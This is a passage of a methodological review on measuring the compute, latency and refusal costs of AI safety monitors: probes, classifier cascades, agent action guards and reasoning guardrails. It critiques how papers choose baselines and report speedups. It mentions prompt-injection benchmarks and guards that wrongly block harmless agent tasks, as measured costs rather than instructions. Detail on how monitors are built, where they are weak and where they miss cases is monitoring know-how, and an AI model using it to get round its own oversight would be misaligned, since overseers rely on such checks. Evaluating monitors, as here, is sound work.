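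Offline review poses a less obvious problem because activations disappear after the reply unless the operator stores them, and they take up far more space than text. A single layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 16 kilobytes per token, and all 80 layers produce 1.3 megabytes. Suppose investigators discover a new kind of misuse and train a probe to look for it in last month's conversations. If they have only the text, they must run the guarded model over it again. This is faster than generating the replies because the model can process all the tokens in parallel, but it takes about the same amount of arithmetic.

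Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found that rerunning the model on the exact tokens gave nearly the same monitoring performance as using the original cache. Their main experiment tested how much a monitor loses when the rerun is not exact. They asked models to judge who was in the wrong in an anecdote and gave a hint about the answer the user wanted. The monitors, small trainable add-ons to the same model, then predicted whether its answer would have been different without the hint. One set of monitors worked from the original conversation, while others worked from a paraphrase, the same text in a different chat format, or a rerun with an additional system prompt.

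Oldfield and colleagues scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models, monitors with the original computation scored 0.96 to 0.98, those with reformatted text 0.95 to 0.97, and those with paraphrases 0.87 to 0.91. Across all experiments, including a second task about hidden instructions in code submissions, the original computation scored at most 0.014 higher than the best alternative. The benefit was often larger for cases where paraphrasing changed the correct label.

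If this result holds more widely, the original activations are useful mainly because they are already available, and reading them improves accuracy only slightly. A developer who has them should use them, but one who would have to recompute them has less reason to prefer a probe to a monitor that reads text. The experiment can't settle that choice because every monitor in it ran on the same model that had produced the answer. It also covered only single-token answers to two-option questions, with no written reasoning.

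### How a cascade's cost changes with its traffic

In a cascade, every conversation incurs the first stage's cost, c₁, and a share e also incurs the second stage's, c₂. The average cost per conversation is therefore

c₁ + e × c₂.

Here c₂ has to be the average cost of the conversations that reach the second stage. These may well be longer than usual, since a long conversation gives a probe more chances to raise an alarm. Using the average for all traffic would then understate the cascade's cost.

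The next table applies the formula to the two designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. In the first, a small classifier screens the traffic, using a third as much compute as the second stage. In the other, a probe screens it using almost no compute. The entries give the total compute as a share of what it would take to run the second stage on all traffic.

| Escalation rate | Small classifier first | Probe first |
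|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 39% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 43% | 10% |
| 20% | 53% | 20% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 67% | 100% | 67% |

The small classifier escalated about 10% of traffic and the probe about 5.5%. The probe design uses less compute in every row, but its total depends much more on the traffic. If the escalation rate doubles from 10% to 20%, total compute rises by less than a quarter with the small classifier in front, but doubles with the probe. An operator who buys enough capacity for an average day could run short during an attack, when the second stage matters most.

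Escalation rates vary widely between kinds of traffic. Lin and colleagues tested a cascade in which PGuard passes suspicious responses to a larger guard model. On Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses, so the cascade avoided about 99.8% of calls to the larger model. In a separate test, six other versions of PGuard flagged 0.14% to 0.24% of responses on Alpaca but 4.4% to 5.4% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Depending on the version, the larger model would handle about 20 to 37 times as many responses on WildChat. The 99.8% reduction measured on Alpaca would therefore be a poor guide to the budget of a public chatbot.

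McKenzie and colleagues make the cost predictable by fixing the escalation rate in advance. Their system ranks conversations by probe score and sends a language model a set percentage from the middle of the ranking, where the probe is least certain. On a day with many ambiguous conversations, however, some will not get the second check.

Their results also show how much a compute saving can shrink when the system that uses less compute has to perform equally well. The probe alone used about a million times less compute than a fine-tuned monitor with 8 billion parameters, but it did not perform as well. With thresholds set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. To match the fine-tuned monitor's AUROC, the cascade had to send it 40% of conversations, and so used 2.5 times less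 compute than the monitor alone.

A cascade can also fit inside a single probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add terms that multiply activations together, first in pairs and then in larger groups. The system stops once the estimated probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1, so only ambiguous prompts need the later terms. With three stages, the average cost is c₁ + e₂ × c₂ + e₃ × c₃, where e₂ and e₃ are the shares of all traffic that reach the second and third stages. The cascade classified prompts about as well as the full set of terms and used only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. All the stages use the same activations, so the operator needs access to the guarded model's activations but doesn't have to keep a second language model in memory.

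### Cost per call and cost per task

For agents, a safety method's overhead depends on the number of checks as well as the overhead of each one. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to inspect each action an agent proposes, such as sending an email, before the agent carries it out. The model generates a short analysis and then a verdict, about 196 tokens in all. They measured its speed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads.

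Each call took 599.9 milliseconds. The average task had 4.22 calls, so checking took 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time. A developer could truthfully advertise either "0.6 seconds" or "7%", which would give quite different impressions. Zheng and colleagues do not state which GPU they used for the timings or how busy it was.

The percentage depends on the agent as much as on the guard. If 2.53 seconds is 7.24% of the total, the whole task takes about 35 seconds, of which about 32.4 go on everything except the guard. With g for the guard's time and a for the rest, the guard's share is

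g / (g + a).

If the rest of the task took twice as long, the guard's share of the total time would fall to 3.8%. If it took half as long, the share would rise to 13.5%, even though the guard's speed would be the same in both cases. The share is also slightly lower than the overhead, which is the guard's time as a percentage of the time for the rest of the task (2.53 seconds is 7.8% of 32.4 seconds). The difference is larger for slower monitors. A monitor that takes half the total time has an overhead of 100%.

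The time a guard takes per call can understate the time it adds to a task. ShieldAgent, an older guard, took 896.3 milliseconds per call, about 50% longer than StepGuard. Per task, it took 5.25 seconds, more than twice as long as StepGuard, because the agent also made more calls (5.86 instead of 4.22). One likely reason for the extra calls is that when a guard blocks an action, the agent is told to reconsider and may try something else.

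The additional attempts also take up the agent's time. ShieldAgent accounted for 12.04% of total task time, which implies tasks of about 43.6 seconds, nearly 9 seconds longer than with StepGuard. The guard itself took less than 3 of those extra seconds. The agent and its tools took the rest, which neither the cost per call nor the guard's share of the total includes. Total task time with and without the guard would be a better measure.

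StepGuard needs more FLOPs per token than the model it guards. It uses all 4 billion of its parameters for each token, while the agent in these tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion. StepGuard still takes up a small share of the time because it writes little and because the task also includes other work, such as running tools.

### Training, labels and false alarms

Training often accounts for little of a safety method's compute. Zheng and colleagues needed about 8 GPU-hours to train StepGuard. If each check occupied a whole GPU of the same kind, running the guard on about 11,400 tasks would take as long as training it, and a busy service could handle that many tasks within a day. McKenzie and colleagues leave training out of their cost comparison. They spent about $7,000 on computing for their entire project, including failed experiments.

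Data and repeated work can cost more than compute. Lin and colleagues trained PGuard on about 327,000 examples, of which Alibaba had annotated 157,000 in-house. PGuard also depends on the internal layout of the guarded model, so each new model needs its own choice of layers and training run, even within the same model family. A separate guard model reads text and can usually stay in place when the guarded model changes. It uses more compute per token, but a developer who releases new models every few weeks may offset some of that expense by saving engineering time.

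False positives are a cost to users that no measurement of compute includes. The versions of PGuard flagged an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary text queries. For a service with a million harmless queries a day, that would be about 37,000 to 51,000 flags. Separate guard models did no better overall, with averages from 3.1% to 7.8%. The harm depends on what happens after a flag, which Lin and colleagues leave to the operator. A second check uses some compute, while a refusal leaves someone with a legitimate question without an answer. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their production system, but that system looks for a much narrower range of dangers.

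A guard's false positives can add more compute per completed task than running the guard does. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes both malicious and harmless tasks, the agent completed 70.9% of the harmless tasks without a guard and 52.8% with StepGuard. If failed tasks take as much compute as successful ones, the compute per completed task rises by a factor of 70.9 / 52.8, or about 34%, before counting the compute used by the guard itself. That is several times the 7.8% that StepGuard's own running time added on AgentDojo. Completion fell less on AgentDyn, from 73.3% to 66.7%, and rose slightly on AgentDojo. ShieldAgent was the most effective guard at stopping malicious tasks on AgentHarm, but the agent completed only 18.7% of the harmless ones with it, which under the same assumption means nearly four times the unguarded agent's compute per completed task.

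## What a saving is compared with

A safety method's overhead is measured against the guarded model running alone. A saving is measured against another way of protecting the model, which the developer chooses. Hoefler and Belli's first rule limits that freedom: authors should name the base case of any speedup and give its absolute performance. In slides about the rules, Hoefler (2017) describes failing to do this as the most common and oldest known problem, first seen in 1988. Hoefler also says more generally that authors should never report a ratio without the absolute values behind it, a rule that covers safety tools.

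### Why a slow baseline gives a large speedup

A speedup is the baseline's time divided by the new method's time, so a slower baseline gives a larger speedup. Suppose a new program takes 2 seconds on 100 processors. On one processor the same program takes 120 seconds, partly because it still does the bookkeeping needed to coordinate 100. A good program written for a single processor takes 30 seconds. The developer can correctly report a speedup of 60 over the first baseline or 15 over the second. Doubling the baseline's time raises the speedup as much as halving the new program's time, and is much easier.

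In *Scalability! But at what COST?*, McSherry, Isard and Murray (2015) introduced a measure for systems that spread data processing over many processors. A system's COST is the amount of hardware it needs before it outperforms a competent program running on a single thread (one stream of instructions on one processor core). Many systems from two leading conferences had a surprisingly large COST, often hundreds of cores. Their developers could still report good speedups, because a system that creates a lot of extra work can spread that work over more cores.

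Around 2010, papers often reported that GPUs were 10 to 100 times as fast as CPUs, largely because the CPUs were running sequential, poorly optimised code. When the CPU code was well optimised, GPUs were about 2.5 times as fast.

For AI safety tools, four baselines are common or ought to be.

| Compared with | What a reader can learn | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | How much protection adds to the bill | The percentage depends on which model is guarded |
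| The developer's previous version | Whether the developer has improved | The previous version may have been wasteful |
| The best rival | Whether to switch | The rival may run on other hardware or with less tuning |
| The simplest method that might do | Whether the new idea is needed | Developers may leave it out |

The simplest baseline depends on the tool. For a guardrail that reasons before deciding, it is the same model trained to give only a verdict. For a probe, it is a classifier that reads the text. For a cascade, it is one up-to-date classifier that checks everything.

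### Anthropic's 40x

In the abstract of their January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues report that their production system reduces compute by 40x compared with their exchange classifier. Their table of the four systems they built or tested gives each one's compute relative to the last-generation pair of classifiers. The final column below divides each figure by the production system's 3.5.

| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic | Saving from moving to the production system |
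|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 29x |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 43x |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 7.9x |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | – |

The 40x saving in the abstract is the 43x in the table, rounded down. Both figures compare the new system with the exchange classifier, an intermediate step that used 50% more compute than the last-generation system. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a saving of 8x over the two-stage cascade, but they do not state the saving over the last-generation system, which the new one replaced. That saving is about 29x, so choosing the exchange classifier as the baseline makes the headline figure 50% larger.

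This choice is defensible. The exchange classifier was harder to break than the last-generation pair, although the evidence rests on a small number of finds. A company that wants at least that much protection could not have kept the older pair and would otherwise have had to run the exchange classifier. For a reader who wants to know how much less compute Anthropic now uses for this job than before, 29x is the right figure.

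The same paper also reports a 100x saving, from an offline experiment on saved red-teaming conversations. The baseline was a newer classifier, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, running on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues put a probe in front of it. Whenever the probe raised an alarm, they ran the classifier and averaged the two scores. The combination stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used one hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the classifier must have run on only about 1% of the material. The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic, which limits the saving there to 1 / 0.055, or about 18x, against the same baseline.

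### Where the saving came from

Moving from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade reduced compute by 5.4x, but Cunningham and colleagues also replaced the model underneath the classifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, with Haiku 4.5 and optimised the software that runs it. They report that the updated second-stage classifier alone gives a 3x reduction. Running it on all traffic would therefore take 150 / 3, or 50, on the table's scale.

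The cascade's first stage uses about one-third as much compute as its second. The whole cascade needs 43.3% of the compute of running the second stage on everything, a saving of about 2.3x. Multiplying the two savings (3 × 2.3) gives about 6.9x, well above the reported 5.4x. In the table's units, a 6.9x saving would put the cascade's compute at about 21.7, but it was 27.8.

Rounding could explain the difference, but this seems unlikely. If "3x" stood for 2.5x and "one-third" for 0.36, the product would be 5.4x. The production system has a compute figure of 3.5 and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the figure for its second stage would be about 64 if it ran on everything. The two-stage cascade gives the same number, since 27.8 / 0.433 is also about 64. Both second stages use Haiku 4.5. If 64 is right, the update saved about 2.3x, and the reported 3x may be a measure of something slightly different.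 But this assumes that escalated conversations are of average length and that the two second stages use the same amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues do not publish enough to settle the matter.

On either reading, the newer model and software account for at least as much of the 5.4x as the cascade does. The older design would have benefited from them too. A fairer test of the new design compares the production system with a single up-to-date exchange classifier that checks all traffic. That classifier's compute figure would be between 50 and 64, so the saving is between 14x and 18x. Another company that copied the design could hope for a saving in this range if its probe escalated a similar share of traffic. It couldn't copy the rest of the 43x, which came from improvements to Anthropic's own models and software.

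### A percentage of which model?

Readers can't work out from these ratios alone how much compute the classifiers add to running Claude, because that requires a comparison with the model with no safety method. In its announcement of the new system, Anthropic gives an overhead of 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers and roughly 1% for the new one. The 1% applies "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", but the system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its month of testing on production traffic.

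The choice of model matters because the overhead is a percentage of the guarded model's compute. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models. Anthropic does not publish how much compute Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5 needs, but if Opus 4 used three times as much per conversation, the same classifiers would add 1% to the compute for Opus 4 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5. An overhead of 3% would still be low, and far below 23.7%.

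The guarded model changed twice across the four systems in the table. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 hardly affects their comparison of robustness, because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The changes of model affect the comparison of compute only if the column compares overhead percentages rather than the classifiers' own compute. The caption fits either reading, but Cunningham and colleagues attribute the 50% increase to a larger classifier now reading the answers, which suggests that they compared the classifiers' own compute.

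Multiplying the old 23.7% by 0.035 gives 0.83%, which rounds to the announced 1%. Anthropic may have calculated its figure this way, but the calculation is valid only if the last-generation classifiers also added 23.7% to the compute for Opus 4.

### The refusals have a different baseline

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for the original classifiers. Anthropic's announcement describes the change as an 87% drop. But the drop is only 32% when measured against the last-generation system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic according to the paper's table.

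Per million queries, these rates equal 3,800 refusals for the original classifiers, 730 for the last generation, 380 for the exchange classifier and 500 for the production system. About 93% of the improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came between the original classifiers and the last-generation system in the table, before any of the paper's new ideas were applied. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain this earlier improvement. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures also measure slightly different things, since Anthropic describes the first as an increase in refusals caused by the classifiers and the second as a refusal rate.

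Comparisons are clearer when compute and refusals are measured against the same baseline. The production system uses 29x less compute than the last generation and refuses about a third fewer queries. It also uses 43x less compute than the exchange classifier, but refuses about a third more queries. The paper's headline comparisons use the exchange classifier for compute and the original classifiers for refusals, the most flattering baseline available for each. Small differences in refusal rates may also reflect changes in what users asked, because different models handled the traffic.

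Anthropic has good reasons not to publish absolute costs. Competitors could use the compute or dollars spent per query to estimate the size of its models and its profit margins. Cunningham and colleagues name the baseline whenever they give a ratio, disclose how much the updated classifier contributed, and print the table from which a reader can calculate the less flattering figures. Few companies disclose that much about a system in production. Hoefler and Belli's rule requires both a named base case and its absolute performance, and Cunningham and colleagues provide only the first. They could come close to satisfying both requirements without revealing any absolute cost by giving the overhead of all four systems on the same guarded model.

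### Guardrails that reason without writing

Guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can be more accurate, but they are slow. In *RealGuard*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to reason in a few internal steps instead. At each step, the model takes its own activations as the next input without turning them into words. A separate small model can write an explanation later on request.

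Liu and colleagues report speedups of 12.6x to 15.7x over GuardReasoner, which writes about 265 tokens of reasoning per input. They also give absolute times and include the simplest baseline, the same models trained to output only the labels. The table shows the average milliseconds per input, with eight inputs processed together.

| Parameters | GuardReasoner | Labels only | RealGuard | Speedup over GuardReasoner | Speedup over labels only |
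|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 425 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 15.7x | 1.08x |
| 3 billion | 622 | 49.9 | 49.2 | 12.6x | 1.01x |
| 8 billion | 792 | 67.7 | 56.8 | 13.9x | 1.19x |

RealGuard is hardly faster than a labels-only model, which does not reason at all. Even this small difference probably comes from the measurement or the software, because RealGuard writes about as many tokens and performs one to three internal steps on top, which should make it slightly slower. RealGuard is more accurate, with an F1 score 1.2 to 2.1 points higher than that of the labels-only models. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed harm and false alarms. Someone who already uses a fast guardrail can therefore expect a modest gain in accuracy and no gain in speed.

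RealGuard's best rival was the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guardrails that output labels directly. It took 54.3 milliseconds and had an average F1 score of 84.5 under the more favourable of two ways of interpreting its labels. The largest RealGuard took 56.8 milliseconds and scored 84.9.

Liu and colleagues also report that RealGuard uses up to 166.7 times fewer reasoning tokens than GuardReasoner, counting each internal step as one token. This ratio leaves out the tokens both systems use to state their verdicts. When those are included, the 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner generates about 285 tokens and RealGuard needs about 16 tokens and steps combined. That ratio is about 17, much closer to the measured speedup of 13.9x.

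An earlier version of RealGuard, called LatentGuard, had speedups of 8.9x to 11.2x. The new version takes about 30% less time, but GuardReasoner's times appear to be the same in both versions. Liu and colleagues may have improved their own software without rerunning the baseline, or the improvement may not have applied to GuardReasoner. Authors who speed up their own method should say which of these explains an unchanged baseline.

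The figures for LatentGuard come from a comparison in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). The paper's own guardrail, LR-Guard, learns from a slower one called ARBITER, which writes the case that a prompt is harmless, then the case that it is harmful, then weighs the two. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 special tokens that the model can process all at once. Islam and colleagues timed both guardrails on the same H100 GPU.

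| Output | One prompt at a time | 50 prompts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 9,360 to 70 ms (133x) | 558 to 25 ms (22.6x) |
| Verdict and the phrases that make a prompt unsafe | 9,821 to 505 ms (19.4x) | 664 to 61 ms (10.9x) |
| The same, with the reasoning reconstructed as text | 9,821 to 2,800 ms (3.5x) | 664 to 145 ms (4.6x) |

The speedup ranges from 3.5x to 133x for the same two guardrails on the same chip. The 19.4x in Islam and colleagues' abstract is for the full output with one prompt at a time. A busy service would process many prompts together, so the speedup with batching, 10.9x, is probably more relevant to it.

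They also collected results for similar guardrails from other papers. Because the hardware and batch sizes differed, they compared each guardrail's speedup over its own reasoning baseline rather than absolute times. However, this gives an advantage to the guardrail with the slowest baseline. LPG, for example, had a speedup of 11.2x but took 748 milliseconds per input, while the largest LatentGuard had a speedup of 8.9x and took 89 milliseconds.

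Absolute times from different papers can't be compared reliably either. The 8-billion-parameter version of another guardrail, CoLaGuard, took nearly six times as long in its developers' tests (342 milliseconds) as in those of Liu and colleagues (58.7 milliseconds). Islam and colleagues acknowledge that these guardrails still need to be compared on identical hardware, with the same batch sizes and settings. Such a test should also include guardrails that don't reason, which they did not time.

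### Four million times cheaper to train

Two small amounts of compute can differ by a very large ratio. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) trained linear probes to detect attempts to get private information out of an AI agent. One of their baselines was a probe built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training this baseline took 10.07 quadrillion FLOPs, 4.08 million times the 2.47 billion used to train the linear probe.

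A GPU that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second could do the larger calculation in about 10 seconds. Even if it ran at a tenth of its peak rate, the developer would save under two minutes of one GPU's time, and only once per training run. After training, both probes use 7,170 FLOPs and take 0.055 milliseconds per prompt. Their accuracy was also close. Both caught every attack in the test, and the autoencoder probe wrongly flagged only 0.0054% of harmless prompts.

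Das and Fioretto also compared the linear probe with Llama Guard 4, a guardrail model from Meta. The size of the saving depends on what they measured:

| Measure | Llama Guard 4 | Linear probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per prompt | 2.67 trillion FLOPs | 7,170 FLOPs | 372 million |
| Time added per prompt | 381 ms | 0.055 ms | about 6,900 |
| Time for the whole response | 6.41 s | 6.03 s | 1.06 |

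All three ratios are correct. A user would notice only the last, the 6% cut in response time. An operator would also care about the chips and memory needed to run a second model. Das and Fioretto deserve credit for reporting total response time next to the much larger ratios.

A filter that performs fewer FLOPs can still take longer. For conversations with several turns, Das and Fioretto used a larger guarded model and measured the time until a filter stopped an unsafe request. The probe took 632 milliseconds and Llama Guard took 549, although the probe performed about 261 million times fewer FLOPs. The probe was probably slower because it has to wait for the guarded model to process the conversation, whereas Llama Guard can read the text directly.

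Llama Guard was also a weak baseline for accuracy. Its developers trained it to recognise general kinds of harm, whereas the probe had learned from examples of the same task. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 76% of the harmless prompts in the single-turn test, even though Das and Fioretto gave it the relevant privacy rules. Beating it shows that a specialised tool can outperform a general one, which is a weaker result than showing that a probe outperforms a text classifier trained on the same examples.

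### Would reading the text do as well?

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compares probes with stronger baselines. For each of four tasks, Gao built one monitor from the visible text, one from activations and one from both. Some of the text monitors used both word and phrase counts and forecasts of what was likely to happen next, which a 14-billion-parameter language model made from the same text. If the combined monitor does no better than the text monitor, the probe adds nothing to what the text already shows.

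There is a theoretical reason to make the text monitor strong. A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the input lacks. Gao states this formally as

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where Y is the outcome, A the activations, O everything the model could see, and I the information that A gives about Y once O is known. A text monitor with unlimited ability could therefore match any probe. Real monitors have limited ability, and a probe can help them by making useful information easier to extract. How much it helps depends on how good the text monitor is already.

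The table gives the share of true cases that the monitors caught, at thresholds chosen to keep false alarms at or below 5%.

| Task | Text monitor | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes requests | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Predicting whether a model will refuse | 61.3% | 71.9% |
| Predicting whether an agent will follow an attacker's instruction | 5.3% | 2.6% |

The activations helped considerably with high-stakes requests and somewhat with refusals. They did not help on the AgentDojo agent task, where the text monitor caught 2 of 38 cases and the combined monitor caught 1. At a looser threshold, both caught the same 22. The fourth task was to predict whether a web-browsing agent would fail. Gao had too few harmless examples to set a reliable threshold, and the activations improved the ranking of cases by too little to distinguish from chance.

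The gain was largest on the task with the weakest text monitor, which used only words and phrases. On the refusal and agent tasks, the text monitor also used the language model's forecasts. This pattern is consistent with a weak baseline making probes look more useful, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that Gao does not compare gains across them. A better test would use the same task throughout and strengthen the text monitor step by step.

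A probe that adds no accuracy may still save compute. On the agent task, the activation-only monitor and the text monitor each caught 2 of 38 cases at the strict threshold. At the looser threshold, they caught 20 and 22, and both set off nearly twice as many false alarms as intended. Extracting the activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight, while the text monitor needed forecasts from a separate language model. Gao did not give the monitors equal compute and so draws no conclusion about which uses it more efficiently, but suggests that a low-compute probe could still be useful in a cascade. To measure that saving, a developer would have to compare the cascade with the text monitor that uses the least compute while catching as many cases at the same false positive rate.

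## Telling a real difference from noise

Even with a well-chosen baseline, the same measurement can give a different result each time. Hoefler and Belli ran Linpack, the standard program for ranking supercomputers, 50 times on one machine. Linpack solves a large system of linear equations, and every run did the same arithmetic. The fastest run reached 77.38 trillion FLOPs per second and the slowest 61.23. A developer who timed the "old" version on the slowest run and the "new" one on the fastest would have reported a 26% speedup, even though the two programs were identical.

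Run times on a supercomputer vary because other jobs share the network and because a job's processes may sit close together one day and far apart the next. On a language model server, they vary because requests arrive at slightly different moments and end up in different batches, and because chips slow down when they get hot. Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020), in *Duet Benchmarking*, point out that some causes of variation, such as a program's layout in memory, rarely change until the program restarts. Timing thousands of requests on a server that never restarts therefore misses part of the variation. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that throughput varied by only 0.31% between repeated runs, but all 12 runs used the same server process.

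Careful procedure can remove much of the noise. Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, tested three small language models on one GPU, repeating each configuration five times. Under their loosest procedure, the median time to the first token had a standard deviation across repetitions of 15.2% of the mean. This fell to 2.2% when they ran the tests one after another, restarted the server for each prompt length, warmed it up before every run and left ten seconds between runs. They introduced these controls cumulatively, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

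### Intervals and comparisons

Four in five of the security papers that van der Kouwe and colleagues surveyed gave no indication of variation. Hoefler and Belli's fifth rule asks for confidence intervals whenever measurements vary. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of experiments. For the mean of n runs it is

x̄ ± t × s / √n,

where x̄ is the mean, s is the standard deviation of the runs and t is a multiplier from a standard table. For 50 runs t is 2.01. For three runs it is 4.30, because three runs give a poor estimate of s.

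The formula assumes that the runs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or that there are enough of them for the shape not to matter. The sixth rule is to check this. Run times often don't follow a normal distribution, because many things can delay a run but nothing can make it faster than the hardware allows. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) gives results for three separate launches of each set-up. The typical variation was 0.4%, but in a few cases one launch differed from the others by 9% to 19%. Someone who saw only the typical cases would badly underestimate the chance of a misleading result.

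For skewed data, the median is safer than the mean, and its confidence interval doesn't have to assume a normal distribution. If a researcher sorts 50 runs by time, the interval from the 18th to the 33rd contains the true median at least 95% of the time. Three runs are too few for a 95% interval, since even the full range from fastest to slowest has only a 75% chance of containing the true median.

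The seventh rule is to make statistically sound comparisons. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If they overlap, the difference may still be real, and checking requires an interval for the difference itself. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* uses such intervals to compare the throughput of two ways of splitting a model between two machines. One way was clearly faster in 93 of 96 comparisons. The paper lists the other three as undecided, which is more accurate than calling them ties.

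### Averaging times, rates and ratios

Hoefler and Belli illustrate their rules on averages with a program that performs 100 billion FLOPs and takes 10, 100 and 40 seconds in three runs. The mean time is 50 seconds, so the program averages 2 billion FLOPs per second. The rates of the three runs are 10, 1 and 2.5 billion, and their arithmetic mean is 4.5 billion, more than twice the right answer. It is too high because it gives the 10-second run as much weight as the 100-second one. The harmonic mean, which is the number of runs divided by the sum of the inverted rates, gives the right answer:

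3 / (1/10 + 1/1 + 1/2.5) = 2.

The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three rates, is 2.9, which is also wrong. This is why the rule is to average costs with the arithmetic mean and rates with the harmonic mean.

The rule against averaging ratios matters for safety tools because an overhead percentage is a ratio. Suppose a guardrail adds 50 milliseconds to each of two requests, one of which takes 100 milliseconds without it and the other 10 seconds. The overheads are 50% and 0.5%, and their average is about 25%. But the guardrail adds a total of 0.1 seconds to 10.1 seconds of work, which is 1%. The geometric mean of the two slowdowns (1.5 and 1.005) hardly helps, since it implies an overhead of 23%. A company estimating its computing bill needs the 1% figure. If it worries about users with short requests, it should report those requests separately.

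### The slowest requests

The eighth rule is to check whether a mean or median is useful at all. For a guardrail that users have to wait for, neither is enough. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Uber uses to check each request before it reaches an AI agent and each response before it reaches the user. Neither check can run in the background, so the user waits for both. The median latency is 19 to 25 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile, which only one check in a hundred exceeds, rises from 77 to 104 milliseconds as the load grows.

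A conversation with ten requests and ten responses involves 20 checks. If one check in a hundred is slow, and slow checks occur independently, the chance of at least one slow check in the conversation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Slow requests can take many times as long as typical ones. One version of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a guardrail for screening prompts, had a median latency of 41 milliseconds, a mean of 53 and a 99th percentile of 326. In tests by Olympio and colleagues, the 99th-percentile time to first token was 8 to 95 times the median for 32,000-token prompts, depending on the model. Load had an even larger effect, raising the median across their tests from 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users to 12 seconds with 500.

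A cascade can make the mean especially misleading. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluate a detector that sends about 10% of requests to a slower second stage. The median latency is 53 milliseconds, the mean 104, the 95th percentile 571 and the 99th 612. These figures fit together if about 90% of requests take around 53 milliseconds and the rest around 560, since

0.9 × 53 + 0.1 × 560 ≈ 104.

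Hardly any requests would then take close to the mean of 104 milliseconds. Most would take half the mean, and the rest more than five times the mean. The median would not change even if the second stage took a minute.

Estimating a high percentile takes many requests. In a sample of 100, there is a 37% chance that none is slower than the true 99th percentile, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. High percentiles also vary more between runs. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, the server's throughput was repeatable to within about 0.3%, but its slowest response times varied by whole percentage points when it was nearly full.

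### Probes that seemed to speed up the model

Noise is a particular problem for activation probes because their overhead is so small. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that runs probes on a model while it generates text. Khatri measured the library's overhead on a laptop CPU using GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters. Each test generated 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts, and Khatri ran every test three times. The baseline was GPT-2 without any of the library's code.

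Eight main scenarios added the library with different numbers and kinds of probes. Some probes ran inline, making the model wait, and others ran in the background. The table shows four of the eight scenarios, with standard deviations over the three repeats.

| Scenario | Tokens per second | Change from baseline | Time inside inline probes, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.3 ± 1.1 | – | – |
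| Library without probes | 21.9 ± 0.1 | +2.9% | – |
| Eight simple probes, inline | 22.7 ± 1.3 | +6.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Eight larger probes, inline | 20.5 ± 1.6 | −3.7% | 1.28 ms |
| Eight larger probes, background | 21.6 ± 0.5 | +1.4% | – |

All eight scenarios were within 7% of the baseline, which had a standard deviation of 5%. Six of them were faster than the baseline, although extra work can't make a model faster. Khatri notes that the baseline ran first. Every comparison uses the same three baseline runs, so if those were slow by chance, or because the laptop had not settled, all the scenarios would look faster than they were. The interval formula gives a range of 18.6 to 24.0 tokens per second for the baseline's true speed, and the averages of all eight scenarios fall in that range.

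Khatri gives no overhead figure, reporting only that the overhead was indistinguishable from noise in these runs, and makes no claim about GPUs. A less careful developer could have advertised "no overhead" or even a 6% speedup. Three repeats were still enough to reveal a large effect. When Khatri added a probe that deliberately paused for 100 milliseconds per token, and made the model wait for it, throughput fell by 53%.

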